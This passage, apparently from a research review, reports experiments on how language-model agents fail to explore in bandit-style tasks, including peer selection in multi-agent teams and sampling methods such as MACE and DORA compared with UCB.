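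The evidence is clearer when the gap between the peers' accuracies is larger. Even when peer A was right 10% of the time and peer B 50%, Qwen2.5-7B frequently sent almost every question to A, which loses about 20 correct answers per 50 questions. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two, though much less steadily than UCB. GPT-5 is the newest model in any of these bandit tests, so the failure rates may not hold for models released since.

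Another experiment tested whether runs lock in because the model lacks a good rule or because it can't carry one out. Qwen2.5-7B chose between two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. Choi and colleagues counted a run as locked in if the model chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| Who calculates the scores | Locked in on the worse peer | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ordinary prompt) | 50.0% | 20.0 |
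| The model, with UCB's formula in the prompt | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| A calculator, and the model then chooses | 0.0% | 9.9 |
| UCB without the model | 0.0% | 9.8 |

With the ordinary prompt, the model ended on the worse peer as often as if it had picked a peer at random at the start and never switched. The formula helped, but the model chose reliably only when the scores were computed for it, and it then used them almost perfectly.

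The same problem appeared in teams working on real questions. In one test, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held a different passage, and only two passages contained the evidence needed to answer. The agents often kept consulting one peer, although the peer with the useful passage changed from question to question, and they did worse than if they had chosen peers at random. In a mixed team answering science questions, GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen model in 294 of 297 interactions. These agents had explicit instructions to balance exploration and exploitation.

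As a remedy, Choi and colleagues propose MACE, which chooses the peer instead of leaving the choice to the model. It estimates each peer's usefulness from features such as its past success and how much its answer differs from the agent's own, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the peer with the highest total. MACE improved both peer selection and the answers, and its advantage lasted into a second phase in which it no longer updated its estimates. The proof that its regret is of order √T × log T holds only if a peer's usefulness is exactly a weighted sum of the features.

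### Adding variety when the model acts

Raising a language model's temperature setting flattens the probabilities of the next token. This is the most common way to make the model's output more varied, but it works poorly for exploration because it varies tokens, and two differently worded responses can still name the same arm.

Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, measured this with Llama-3.1-8B on a Bernoulli bandit, using 500 rounds and 20 runs per setting. They also tested their own method, DORA, which needs no training. The model lists several candidate actions together, and DORA scores each one by how probable and how consistent its tokens are. It then draws one action with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The draw is uniform when λ is 0 and increasingly favors the highest-scoring action as λ rises to 40 over the run.

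| Method | Suffix failures | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 90% | 90.0 |
| Temperature 1 | 85% | 86.9 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0% | 34.6 |
| Temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 0% | 37.2 |
| DORA | 0% | 28.7 |
| Greedy algorithm | 47% | 48.5 |
| UCB | 1% | 17.6 |

At temperature 0, the model played the best arm in 10% of rounds on average, as it would if it played that arm throughout two runs and never in the other 18. It did much worse than the greedy algorithm, which at least tries each arm once. At temperature 1.5, the suffix failures disappeared, but the model produced more invalid responses and didn't exploit the best arm consistently.

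DORA had the lowest regret of the language-model methods, though its regret was still about 60% higher than UCB's. Its schedule requires knowing the length of the run, which is easy in a bandit but often impossible elsewhere. For text adventure games, Gurjar and colleagues therefore let the model choose at each step whether to explore and how strongly. Their method also discards actions the model has already tried in the same situation. On TextWorld, a set of cooking tasks, it raised the score of Qwen-2.5 7B from 31% with a standard prompting method to 46%.
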